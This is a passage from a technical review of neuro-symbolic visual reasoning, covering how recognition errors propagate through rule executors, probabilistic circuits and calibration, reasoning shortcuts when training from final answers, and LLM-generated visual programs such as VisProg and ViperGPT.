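For addition, the independence assumption fails in the opposite direction. The untuned VLM read all six digits correctly in 54.5% of the three-digit images. If errors were independent and the error rate per digit stayed the same, it would have read all fourteen correctly in 24% of the seven-digit images, but it did so in 52.1%. Its errors must cluster in some images and leave others with none. Task accuracy was within 0.2 points of concept accuracy at all lengths, as expected, since errors rarely cancel out.

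Treating digit errors as independent is a better approximation when each digit arrives as a separate image. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) compares several systems on this easier version of the task. DeepSoftLog got 93.5% of sums right for four-digit numbers. With independent errors at the same rate per digit, it would get 77.7% right for fifteen-digit numbers, and it actually got 77.1%. For the four other systems with results at both lengths, the same calculation underestimated accuracy by one to six percentage points.

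### An error that makes no difference

Whether a recognition error changes the answer under the shape-colour rule depends on the scene. Suppose a scene contains a red, a blue and a yellow square, and a red and a blue circle. The squares break the rule and so do the circles, so the answer is False. If the recogniser mistakes the yellow square for a red one, the red and blue squares still break the rule and the answer is still False. With three possible shapes and three possible colours, there are twenty ways to get one shape or colour wrong in this scene, and none of them changes the answer.

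The answer is True for a scene with three red squares, a blue circle and a yellow triangle, but sixteen of the twenty possible mistakes turn it to False. The other four give the circle or the triangle a wrong colour, which doesn't change the answer because no other object has the same shape.

Recognition errors are therefore much less likely to change the answer when it should be False than when it should be True, at least when several pairs break the rule. This probably partly explains why, in Chen and colleagues' tests on seven-object images, the pipeline answered 92.2% correctly even though the untuned VLM got every shape and colour right only 62.4% of the time. The pipeline's high score is weak evidence of how well the same recogniser would work with a rule like addition, and it could change if the test set had a different mix of True and False scenes.

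### Corrupting the concepts on purpose

Chen and colleagues removed the VLM from the pipeline to separate the effect of recognition errors from any fault in the executor. They took the true concepts of each test image, flipped each one independently with probability p, and fed the result to the compiled circuit. They repeated this five times at each noise level on the three-digit addition and XOR tasks, the three-object shape task, and a simulated driving task with 21 yes-or-no concepts per image.

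With p = 0, concept accuracy and task accuracy were both 100%. Both fell as p rose, but task accuracy was never below strict concept accuracy, because a correct, exact rule gives the right answer for every image whose concepts are all recognised correctly.

This guarantee holds for any pattern of errors but is weak when there are many concepts. If p is 0.05, only about 34% of the driving images keep all 21 concepts intact, so the guarantee alone would allow task accuracy to fall to that level.

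Since the inequality follows from logic, the experiment mainly confirms that the circuits encode the intended rules. The noise is also artificial. A real VLM confuses some digits more than others and can omit objects, so the curves don't show how accuracy would fall under a real shift.

### Keeping the recogniser's probabilities

Hard symbols throw information away. A digit that the recogniser rates at 51% likely to be a 3 looks the same to the executor as one it rates at 99%. The alternative is to keep the probabilities and add up every reading of the image that leads to a given answer:

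p(y | x) = sum, over all concept assignments c with f(c) = y, of p(c_1 | x) × p(c_2 | x) × … × p(c_n | x)

This sum is a weighted model count. In logic, a model is an assignment that satisfies a formula, and its weight here is its probability. Calculating that weight by multiplying the probabilities of the separate concepts assumes that the concepts are independent given the image.

Manhaeve and colleagues show the calculation in DeepProbLog, their extension of the probabilistic logic language ProbLog. One image shows a 0, and the network gives it a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. The other shows a 1, with a probability of 0.2 for 0 and 0.6 for 1. The digits add up to 1 if they are 0 and 1 or if they are 1 and 0, so the probability of that sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. To get there, the system picks out the rules and facts relevant to the query, rewrites them as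 a logical formula, compiles the formula into an SDD, and finally replaces each OR with addition and each AND with multiplication. (The same arithmetic also yields the gradients for training the recogniser on answers alone.)

The sum can rescue an answer that hard symbols lose. Suppose an image shows three squares, two red and one blue, so that the correct answer to the shape-colour check is False. The light is poor, and the recogniser gives each square a probability of 0.6 of being red and 0.4 of being blue. With hard symbols, all three squares count as red and the answer is True. With probabilities, the squares have the same colour only if all are red or all are blue:

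0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.216 + 0.064 = 0.28

The probability of False is therefore 72%, so the system gives the correct answer. "All red" is the most likely single reading of the image, but the readings with mixed colours have a higher combined probability.

For XOR with independent bits, summing over the possible bit values always gives the same answer as taking the XOR of the most probable bits. The probability of an even number of 1s minus that of an odd number is the product of (1 − 2p_i), where p_i is the probability that bit i is a 1. A factor is negative exactly when its bit is more likely to be a 1, so the product is negative, and the more probable answer is 1, when an odd number of bits are more likely to be 1s. The probabilities can still show that the answer is doubtful.

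Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove a general bound on the errors of systems that use such a sum. They measure each error by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the answer and are independent given the image, the error in the answer is at most the sum of the errors in the individual concepts plus twice the error of the circuit. Improving the recogniser therefore cannot lower this bound below twice the circuit's error.

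Their experiments, on familiar kinds of images, show how much the second term can matter. On German traffic signs, which follow a code that people designed, a circuit built from hand-written rules reached 99.94% accuracy, the same as an end-to-end network. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the hand-written version reached 68.5%, while a circuit fitted to data reached 87.3% and the end-to-end network 93.4%. Both circuits used the same four attributes, so the hand-written rules seem to account for much of the shortfall.

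### The cost of the sum

Two seven-digit numbers have fourteen digits between them, and so 10^14 possible readings. Summing the probabilities of these readings one at a time would be impractical, but for addition the system can work through the columns from right to left, keeping only the probability of a carry. XOR is easier still, because the system only has to keep the probability that the digits so far contain an odd number of 1s. A good circuit uses such structure automatically.

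The circuit also has to count every reading exactly once. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a stop sign, and each has an independent probability of 0.4. Replacing OR with addition gives 0.8, which is too high because it counts the case with both twice. The compiler avoids this by rewriting the rule as "a red light, or no red light and a stop sign", which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) calls this property determinism. Another property, decomposability, means that the inputs of an AND gate share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied. When a circuit has suitable properties, computing a rule's probability takes time proportional to the circuit's size, as *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) explains.

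The next difficulty is the size of the circuit. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, and most experts expect that none exists. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) gives the example of a 9 × 9 Sudoku, whose rules consist of 810 conditions of the form "these two cells differ". There are 9^81 ways to fill the grid, and no exact compiler can produce a usable circuit for the rules. A large advantage of hard symbols is that a short program can check a single completed grid in a fraction of a second.

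A general-purpose system can be too slow even for addition. In the comparison by van Krieken and colleagues, the logic language Scallop timed out on fifteen-digit numbers, though two other exact methods finished.

Many systems therefore approximate, most often by treating the parts of a rule as independent. In the example of the three squares, any two squares have the same colour with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Multiplying the results for the three pairs gives about 0.14 for "all the same", half the true value of 0.28. The answer is still False, but the approximation raises the stated confidence from 72% to 86%. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* notes that this approximation can be arbitrarily bad. Its method keeps the links between conditions by storing each condition as a chain of small matrices, multiplying the chains and compressing the product whenever it grows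 too large. On six tasks, including Sudoku and arithmetic, the estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods.

### Overconfident probabilities

Carrying probabilities through the rules is worthwhile only if those probabilities are close to the true chances. In the three-squares example, suppose that the recogniser sees an unfamiliar kind of image and gives each square a probability of 0.99 of being red, while the true chance is still 0.6. The sum now gives a 97% probability that all three have the same colour. This answer is as wrong as the one from hard symbols, and the high probability falsely suggests that it is reliable.

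Recognisers do behave like this. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments. On 2,000 questions about ordinary photographs, the model's confidence was about 0.999 throughout, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. Erol calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in each answer, which is an imperfect measure. Still, with confidence this high, a weighted sum would hardly ever give a different answer from hard symbols.

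Shift tends to make the problem worse. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's uncertainty estimates become less reliable on shifted data. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant to make all its predictions less extreme. This can correct general overconfidence, but it can't separate right readings from wrong ones that have the same score. It also did not solve the problem in that paper's own tests on degraded images.

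The independence assumption also makes recognisers that learn from answers alone overconfident. Van Krieken and colleagues describe two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, that are labelled only as showing different digits. Given only this label, a recogniser should give 50% to "0 and 1" and 50% to "1 and 0". One that treats the digits as independent can't represent this. If it gives each digit a 50% chance of being a 0, it also gives 25% to "0 and 0" and 25% to "1 and 1", which the label rules out. Training therefore pushes it to be certain of one order, whether or not that order is right.

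They measured the effect on a version of digit addition where the training sums don't determine the digits. The figures below give calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence in its concepts and its accuracy. BEARS, from *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), combines several recognisers so that their disagreements show up as uncertainty. The diffusion model is the better of two versions of van Krieken and colleagues' own system, which drops the assumption that concepts are independent.

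| System | Calibration error, familiar data | Calibration error, shifted data | Sums right, familiar data | Sums right, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69.4% | 86.7% | 98.2% | 5.8% |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 36.8% | 37.9% | 99.2% | 6.3% |
| Diffusion model | 4.6% | 11.2% | 99.1% | 28.3% |

Neither DeepProbLog's nearly perfect score on familiar data nor its confidence indicated that it would collapse on shifted data. BEARS cut the calibration error on shifted data by more than half but still got only about one sum in sixteen right. Users can rely on better-calibrated probabilities to decide when to distrust the system or ask for more labels, but the weighted sum can't recover the right answer if the recogniser has learned the wrong digits.

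## Training the recogniser from final answers alone

Because concept labels are costly, many researchers train the recogniser on images and final answers alone. They write the rule in advance and adjust the recogniser until the rule gives the right answers. Training maximises the probability of the correct answer, which is the weighted sum from the previous section. A concept list that leads to that answer counts towards the sum even if it describes the image wrongly. If a wrong reading of the images always leads to the right answer, training does not favour the correct reading over it.

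### Swapping 0 and 1

Suppose each training image shows two handwritten digits, each either 0 or 1, and the answer is their XOR. A recogniser that labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 has 0% concept accuracy but 100% task accuracy, because flipping both digits doesn't change their XOR.

With the same recogniser, the system gets every row of three digits wrong. The recogniser reads 0, 1, 1 as 1, 0, 0, so the XOR comes out as 1 instead of 0. The swap flips all three digits, and flipping an odd number of digits always changes the XOR. In the XOR formula from the previous section, an error rate of e = 1 makes the share of right answers (1 + (−1)^m) / 2, which is 100% for even m and 0% for odd m. Testing the system only on rows of two, four and six digits would therefore not reveal the fault.

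Recognisers do learn the swap in practice. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network on the two-digit task 20 times. It solved the task in every run but swapped the digits in 11, close to the half one would expect when the answers fit both readings equally well. More images wouldn't help, because the training set already contains all four pairs of digits.

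Gaps in the training data create further wrong readings. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse an addition task in which the only training pairs are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two pairs fix the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two allow two wrong readings of the remaining digits:

| Digits in the image | Correct reading | 2 read as 3, 3 as 2, 4 as 3 | 2 read as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 2 |
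|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (training) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 and 4 (training) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 3 and 4 (new) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The rule executor adds correctly in every cell. This kind of ambiguity explains DeepProbLog's collapse on the shifted digit sums in the previous section.

### Shortcuts as optimal solutions

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a recogniser that fits the training answers as well as any recogniser can, but whose concepts differ from the true ones. Because no other recogniser fits those answers better, neither longer training nor more images of the same kind will remove the shortcut.

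They also show how to count the shortcuts, under two assumptions: an image fully determines its concepts, and the concepts fully determine the answer. The pixels then drop out of the problem. A recogniser that always reads the same concepts in the same way amounts to a map α, which turns the true concept list c into the reported list α(c). With f as the rule, the map fits the training answers if

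f(α(c)) = f(c) for every c in the training data

The number of deterministic optima equals the number of maps that pass this test. The correct map always passes, and any other map that passes is a shortcut.

In the two-digit XOR task, if one network reads each digit separately, there are only four possible maps. The network can leave the digits as they are, swap 0 and 1, label everything 0 or label everything 1. The last two always give an XOR of 0, so they fail on pairs of different digits. The first two give the correct XOR for every pair, but the swap is a shortcut because it gets every digit wrong.

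The count depends on the rule, the concept combinations in the training data, the training objective and the recogniser's architecture. XOR on three digits, with all eight combinations in the training data, shows how much the objective and architecture matter.

| What the recogniser can do | Maps that fit every answer |
|---|---|
| Read the three digits together and report any combination for any other | 65,536 |
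| The same, but different combinations must stay different | 576 |
| Base each reported digit on a different digit in the image, in any order | 24 |
| Use the same network for each digit, in the right order | 1 |

The first two figures come from *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023), and the third comes from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024). The 24 maps combine six orders of the digits with four ways of flipping an even number of them. The last figure follows from checking the same four maps as before, because the swap now gives wrong answers. If the training data contain only one combination, the number of maps rises from 24 to 192.

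Marconato and Vergari's team tested how architecture affects shortcut learning on three-digit XOR. They gave the network the true bits instead of images, so poor vision could not cause errors. For each of three training methods, they collected 30 networks that fitted the answers almost perfectly, and all 90 had learned shortcuts. When they made the network treat each digit separately, none of the networks learned shortcuts. When the task was adding two handwritten digits and the training data included every pair, the same change reduced the share of networks with shortcuts from 83–100% to zero.

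Reading each concept separately is easy when an image is a row of digits that a program can cut apart, but much harder in a street scene, where one network has to look at the whole image to find pedestrians, traffic lights and signs. Separate reading also doesn't help when the training data have gaps, as in the addition task with four pairs.

### When the recogniser can't express its doubt

As the previous section explained, a recogniser that treats concepts as independent often can't split its probability between two readings that fit the answers equally well, so it becomes certain of one. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that the usual training objectives cause this overconfidence. They also prove that the best solutions are usually disconnected, so a recogniser can't move gradually from the swapped reading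 to the correct one without getting worse at the task.

Their 2025 paper shows that an independent recogniser can rarely represent the ambiguity. Such a recogniser can express every weighting of the competing readings only if each true concept list has at most one alternative, and the two lists differ in a single concept. XOR fails this test because (0, 1) and (1, 0) differ in both places. The recogniser can express even one such mixture only if the answer fixes some concepts and leaves the others completely free. The rule "the answer is the first digit" meets this condition because it leaves the second digit free, but such rules are of little practical use.

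Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) argued that independence is not a problem, using a task where the answer is 0 only if both digits are 1. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts for an independent recogniser. An image with answer 0 must show two 1s, so the network learns what a 1 looks like. It can then learn what a 0 looks like from pairs with one 1. In their tests on this task, an independent recogniser got 99.9% of concepts right, while one that gave a separate score to each pair of digits got 69% to 76%, depending on the training objective.

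A model that predicts the first digit and then the second given the first did better than one that assumes the digits are independent, but the best training objective depended on the task. With the usual objective, it got 99.9% of concepts right on the task without shortcuts, but its calibration error on XOR, which has shortcuts, was 55%. An objective that spreads probability evenly over all readings consistent with the answer cut that error to 10% but lowered concept accuracy on the other task to 89%. This makes it hard to choose an objective without knowing whether the task has shortcuts.

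Under Marconato and Vergari's two assumptions, every optimal recogniser is a mixture of deterministic ones. If only the correct deterministic map passes the test, it is therefore the only optimal solution, and a recogniser trained to give optimal answers must also recognise the concepts correctly. Takemura and colleagues report that Bortolotti and others extended this result in 2025 to concept bottleneck models that also learn the second step. In these models, eliminating all deterministic shortcuts also eliminates the non-deterministic ones.

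### The rsbench suite

Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark suite, rsbench, collects tasks known to have shortcuts. The arithmetic tasks use handwritten digits. In one of them, MNAdd-EvenOdd, the two digits in each training pair are either both even or both odd. The logic tasks include random formulas over 0s and 1s, patterns of coloured shapes (Kand-Logic), and rendered scenes in which two objects must share a shape and colour. The two driving tasks are BDD-OIA, which uses real dashcam images, and SDD-OIA, which uses rendered ones.

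For every task except BDD-OIA, a generator creates new images from a configuration file. Users can change the rule and choose which concept combinations appear in training and which appear only in the OOD test set. The suite measures the accuracy and F1 score of both answers and concepts. It also measures "concept collapse", roughly the share of concept names that the recogniser never uses. High collapse means the recogniser merges different concepts under one name.

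Bortolotti and colleagues compared two neuro-symbolic systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, with a concept bottleneck model that received labels for some concepts, an ordinary end-to-end network, and a network built on CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. Logic Tensor Networks uses fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Scores are F1, where 1 is perfect.

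| System | Even-odd sums: answers | Even-odd sums: concepts | Shape patterns: answers | Shape patterns: concepts | Driving: answers | Driving: concepts | Driving, new rule: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
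| End-to-end network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP features | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog's results on even-odd sums are the clearest case of a shortcut. The system gets nearly all the sums right while misidentifying nearly all the digits, and it uses only about half of the ten digit names. Low concept scores are weaker evidence of a shortcut for the last two systems, because neither outputs concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues inferred the concepts from the networks' internal activity, using a method that they admit can underestimate concept quality.

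In the driving column with the new rule, an emergency vehicle may cross a red light. The original rule says to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, so a recogniser can confuse the two and still make the right decision. Under the emergency rule, the same confusion could send an ambulance towards a pedestrian. DeepProbLog fell by 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks by 10.

This test changes the rule but keeps the same concepts, so it isn't a covariate shift and doesn't show how well the systems would perform on unfamiliar images. The comparison with the end-to-end systems is hard to interpret because they have no explicit rule to replace. This makes the CLIP-based system's score of 0.81, the highest, rather surprising.

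### Checking a task before training

Researchers can check a task for shortcuts before training. The countrss program in rsbench writes the map α as a table of 0s and 1s and adds a logical condition for each training example, requiring the reported concepts to lead to the correct answer. A model counter then counts the tables that satisfy all the conditions. A count above one means that the task has shortcuts.

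Takemura and colleagues replace the list of training examples with a smaller set of constraints and search for alternative readings using answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to search problems. They prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single wrong reading that fits all the constraints proves that a shortcut exists and can be checked quickly, but ruling out every wrong reading can take impractically long.

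Checking that no two concepts can trade places is not enough to rule out shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three symbols that should mean 0, 1 and 2. The constraints require the second symbol to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. No swap of two meanings satisfies the constraints, but the readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both do. In this example, a label for any one symbol determines the meanings of all three.

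The method was applied to eight rsbench tasks, using two counts. In one count, a recogniser may give two concepts the same name, and in the other, each concept must have a different name.

| Task | Shortcuts if names can repeat | Shortcuts if every name differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit XOR | 1 | 1 |
| Addition with four training pairs | 2 | 0 |
| Even-odd sums | 35 | 1 |
| Equations with digits | 4 | 0 |
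| Rendered objects | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Shape patterns (simplified) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Real driving images | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Rendered driving images | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

For the last four tasks, only two to eight artificial examples represented the rules, so a full training set could rule out many of these shortcuts. The search stopped at 10,000.

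The repair method finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one concept that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. Two-digit XOR needed one fixed meaning and the even-odd sums needed two. The real driving task needed 21, one for each of its 21 concepts, which amounts to labelling every concept. On the rendered driving task the method failed even after 100 rounds, which is puzzling because each round should fix a new concept and there are only 21.

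### Labels and extra tasks

Concept labels are the most reliable remedy, but the number needed can be very large. Marconato, Teso and Passerini show that, for a recogniser that can map any combination of concepts to any other, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations, which is about two million for 21 yes-or-no concepts. A recogniser that recognises each concept separately needs far fewer labels.

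Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found that, on the real driving images, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39% to 61% but lowered its answer F1 from 71% to 68%. A recogniser trained on concept labels alone also reached a concept F1 of only 60%. So most of the remaining errors are probably ordinary recognition errors, made worse by poor annotations for left turns, and removing shortcuts would not fix them.

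Training on several tasks at once can replace concept labels, because a wrong reading then has to give the right answer on every task. In the addition task with four training pairs, also asking for the product would expose both shortcuts. Reading 2 and 4 as 3 and 3 gives a product of 9 instead of 8, and reading 2 and 3 as 4 and 1 gives 4 instead of 6. Marconato and colleagues tried this on three pairs of digits. DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0% after training on sums, 38% after products and 99.8% after both. This approach requires a second question that depends on the same concepts in a different way, and a set of answers to it.

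### Reconstruction and prototypes

Reconstruction adds a second network that has to redraw the image from the recognised concepts and details of style such as handwriting. If the recogniser labels both 2 and 4 as "3", the second network doesn't have the information to draw the right digit. In theory, this prevents the recogniser from merging concepts, without needing any labels. It doesn't prevent swaps, since the second network can draw a 0 whenever it receives a "1".

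*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a few labelled images as anchors instead. The recogniser turns each image into a vector. A concept's prototype is the average vector of its labelled examples, and the closer a new image's vector is to that prototype, the higher the probability the recogniser assigns to the concept. Training on final answers still moves the vectors, but the labelled examples keep each concept's name tied to its intended meaning.

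They compared the remedies on even-odd sums, using DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss, which penalises a network during training for breaking the rule. The scores are concept F1. "Balanced use" means a penalty that encourages the recogniser to use all ten digit names equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
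| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Balanced use | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three of these | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With reconstruction, the recognisers still merged digits and used only about three of the ten names, although in theory reconstruction should prevent merging. Prototypes worked with all three systems and needed only ten labelled images.

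The advantage of prototypes over simpler uses of the same labels varies by task. On shape patterns, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.25 to 0.94, but pretraining an ordinary recogniser on altered copies of the labelled images gave 0.91. On even-odd sums, that simpler method reached only 0.55. Prototypes also need a labelled example of nearly every concept. On shape patterns, their F1 fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none.

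The method is much less convincing on real driving images. With 126 labelled images, concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 between runs. Collapse did fall, from 0.82 to 0.35, so the recogniser merged fewer concepts even though it still identified most of them badly. (The starting score is far below the 39% that Marconato and colleagues measured for DeepProbLog on the same dataset, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.)

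### Showing uncertainty instead of removing it

If labels are unavailable, a system can at least indicate which concepts are ambiguous. BEARS does this by averaging the predictions of several recognisers. The average captures dependencies between concepts, even though each recogniser treats them as independent. Of the 20 networks trained on two-digit XOR, 11 had swapped the digits, so their average would give about 55% probability to the swapped reading and 45% to the correct one, while still answering every XOR question correctly. The method requires training and running several networks, and it works only if they learn different readings.

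Neurosymbolic diffusion models represent the same uncertainty in one network. The model starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them over several steps. Within each step it treats the hidden concepts as independent, but its predictions depend on those already revealed. For an image of two different digits, it can choose 0 or 1 for the first with equal probability and then choose the other value for the second, so it does not have to give any probability to (0, 0) or (1, 1).

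Training such a model is more complicated because it requires examples of concept lists that fit each answer. Finding these is NP-hard in general, so Van Krieken and colleagues use approximations. Their model also got more of the shifted digit sums right than BEARS did, so representing uncertainty better can improve the answers too. However, no model can determine from two-digit XOR answers which digit people call 0.

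If the recogniser has swapped the names of two digits, a person could see this from a single labelled image and swap them back without further training. Merged concepts are harder to repair, because renaming can't separate a pedestrian from a red light once the recogniser reports both in the same way. Uncertainty estimates are most useful in practice for merged concepts, because they show which concepts to label first.

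### Starting from a pretrained model

A VLM prompted to name concepts avoids the cause of these shortcuts. It learned what "zero" and "one" look like from images and text before anyone applied the rule, and the final answers don't change it. Fine-tuning a VLM on concept labels, as Chen and colleagues did, also avoids the problem, because swapping the digits would contradict the labels.

Pretrained features alone don't give the same protection. The CLIP-based system in rsbench scored 0.99 on answers about shape patterns but 0.32 on concepts, although the method for inferring its concepts may have understated the concept score. The system fed CLIP's features for each image into a network trained on final answers, so training didn't require it to use the connection CLIP had learned between images and words. The same could happen to a VLM fine-tuned through the rule on answers alone. Bortolotti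 and colleagues didn't test prompted or fine-tuned VLMs, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, list foundation models among the extensions and open problems of research on shortcuts.

A prompted VLM can still attach the wrong meaning to a concept for other reasons. It may label a parked car an "obstacle" when whoever wrote the driving rule meant to leave that car out, much as VLM labels differed from experts' labels in the tests of concept bottlenecks. Labelled images can reveal such a mismatch only if they include cases where the two meanings differ.

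## Programs written by parsers and language models

In the pipelines described so far, a person supplied the correct rule. When every question needs its own rule, a program generator has to write it, and correct concepts no longer guarantee a correct answer. For example, a pipeline can identify every object correctly but still get a question about cubes wrong because the generated program counts spheres.

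Early program generators, such as the one in NS-VQA, were networks trained for one kind of question. Training them required example programs, which are laborious to collect, or reinforcement learning, which was hard to get working. A trained parser can also fail when a question combines familiar phrases in a new way, a problem the CLOSURE benchmark tests for. Large language models can already write code, so they don't need to be trained for each kind of question.

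### From question to answer

VisProg (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2023) shows a language model a few questions with matching programs and then a new question. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the five modules that VisProg's programs use for question answering. LOC finds a named object and returns a box around it, and CROP cuts out that box. VQA sends the cut-out and a question to a vision model. EVAL combines the replies in a logical expression, and RESULT returns the answer.

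One of their examples is the question of whether an image contains a laptop or chair made of plastic. The program locates and crops both objects, asks the vision model "is it plastic?" about each, and combines the answers with OR. The program is correct, but for a plastic laptop the vision model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30. VisProg kept only the "no", so the final answer was wrong.

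*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses Codex, a code-writing language model, to write ordinary Python. The prompt lists the functions Codex may call, with their inputs, outputs, a short description and some examples, but not their code. The question follows, Codex writes a Python function, and the interpreter runs it on the image. When the question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, the program finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. With eight muffins and two children, the answer is 4.

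Python does the division exactly, but the result depends on Codex's interpretation of "fair" as equal shares and on two counts from an object detector. If the detector misses both children, the program divides by zero and crashes.

Another of their programs relies much more on black boxes. Its task is to find the non-alcoholic drink in a picture of several drinks.

| Step in the program | What carries it out | What can go wrong |
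|---|---|---|
| Find every drink | GLIP, an object detector | It misses a bottle |
| Name each drink | BLIP-2, a VLM | It labels an alcohol-free beer "beer" |
| Decide whether a drink of that name contains alcohol | GPT-3, a language model | It gives a wrong answer |
| Return the drink if the reply is "no" | Python | A reply such as "No, it doesn't" fails to match |

Codex wrote the program, so four learned models affect the answer. Only the loop over the drinks and the comparison with "no" are explicit rules that an executor applies exactly. A reader of the code can see which question the program sent to GPT-3 but not why GPT-3 gave its reply.

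On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2 answering directly. The best system trained on GQA in the same comparison scored 72.1%.

### How often the rule is wrong

Chen and colleagues tested rule writing on its own. They worded each of their four rules in five ways and prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, to turn each description into Boolean formulas. In the table, validity is the share of outputs that compiled into a circuit. Agreement is the share of possible inputs for which a valid formula gives the same output as the true rule.

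| Rule | Validity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of three-digit numbers | 40% | 0.49% |
| XOR of three digits | 100% | 80% |
| Same shape, same colour (three objects) | 80% | 45.31% |
| Driving | 100% | 50.70% |

Some of these figures are worse than they look. The shape-colour rule is False for 37 of the 64 combinations of its six yes-or-no inputs, so a formula that always gave False would agree 58% of the time. For addition, a formula that ignored every carry would still get the whole sum right for (3/4)^10, or 5.6%, of inputs. The driving rule is harder to judge because it has four outputs, and 50.7% would be better than guessing if all four had to match. All five generated versions of this rule compiled, which shows that compiling is a poor test of correctness.

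The addition result reflects the language as much as the model. Given only that the answer is the sum of two numbers, the model had to work out how to build an adder from logic gates, whereas in Python the same rule is a plus sign. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, found a similar effect when they had GPT-4o write programs for several systems and checked how many ran without errors. On human-written questions about CLEVR scenes, 64% to 70% of programs ran in two systems with their own notation, compared with 95% for ViperGPT and 97% for NePTune, which both use Python. On descriptions of objects in photographs, 23% ran in a system that uses the logic language ProbLog, 49% in ViperGPT and 99% in NePTune, so using Python did not guarantee that programs would run. Many of ViperGPT's failures came from selecting an object by a fixed position in a list.

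Accuracy also depends on which model writes the program. Chen and colleagues ran ViperGPT on addition, XOR and the shape-colour rule with programs written by GPT-4o and by CodeLlama-13B, a smaller open model. Each task used one program for all 3,000 test images, so a single mistake in the code could ruin the whole run. GPT-4o wrote three correct programs. CodeLlama-13B got XOR right but made logical mistakes in the other two, and its accuracy on addition was close to 0%.

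Even with a correct program from GPT-4o, ViperGPT got only 19.7% of three-digit sums right and almost none with seven digits, because its detector failed to pick out the individual digits. It also took about ten times as long as the pipeline with a circuit, since a program may call several models for each image.

### Program errors and vision errors

Wan and colleagues inspected 100 random examples from each of three benchmarks by hand and also found that most of VisProg's errors came from the vision models. Very few came from the programs, which DeepSeek-V3 had written.

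This is compatible with the poor results for Qwen2.5-7B, because DeepSeek-V3 is a far larger model and had worked examples to follow. VisProg programs are also easy to write correctly, because they can leave most of the reasoning to the vision model, which is a black box. For example, to answer a question about what a large door is made of, the program locates the door, crops the image and passes the original question to the vision model unchanged.

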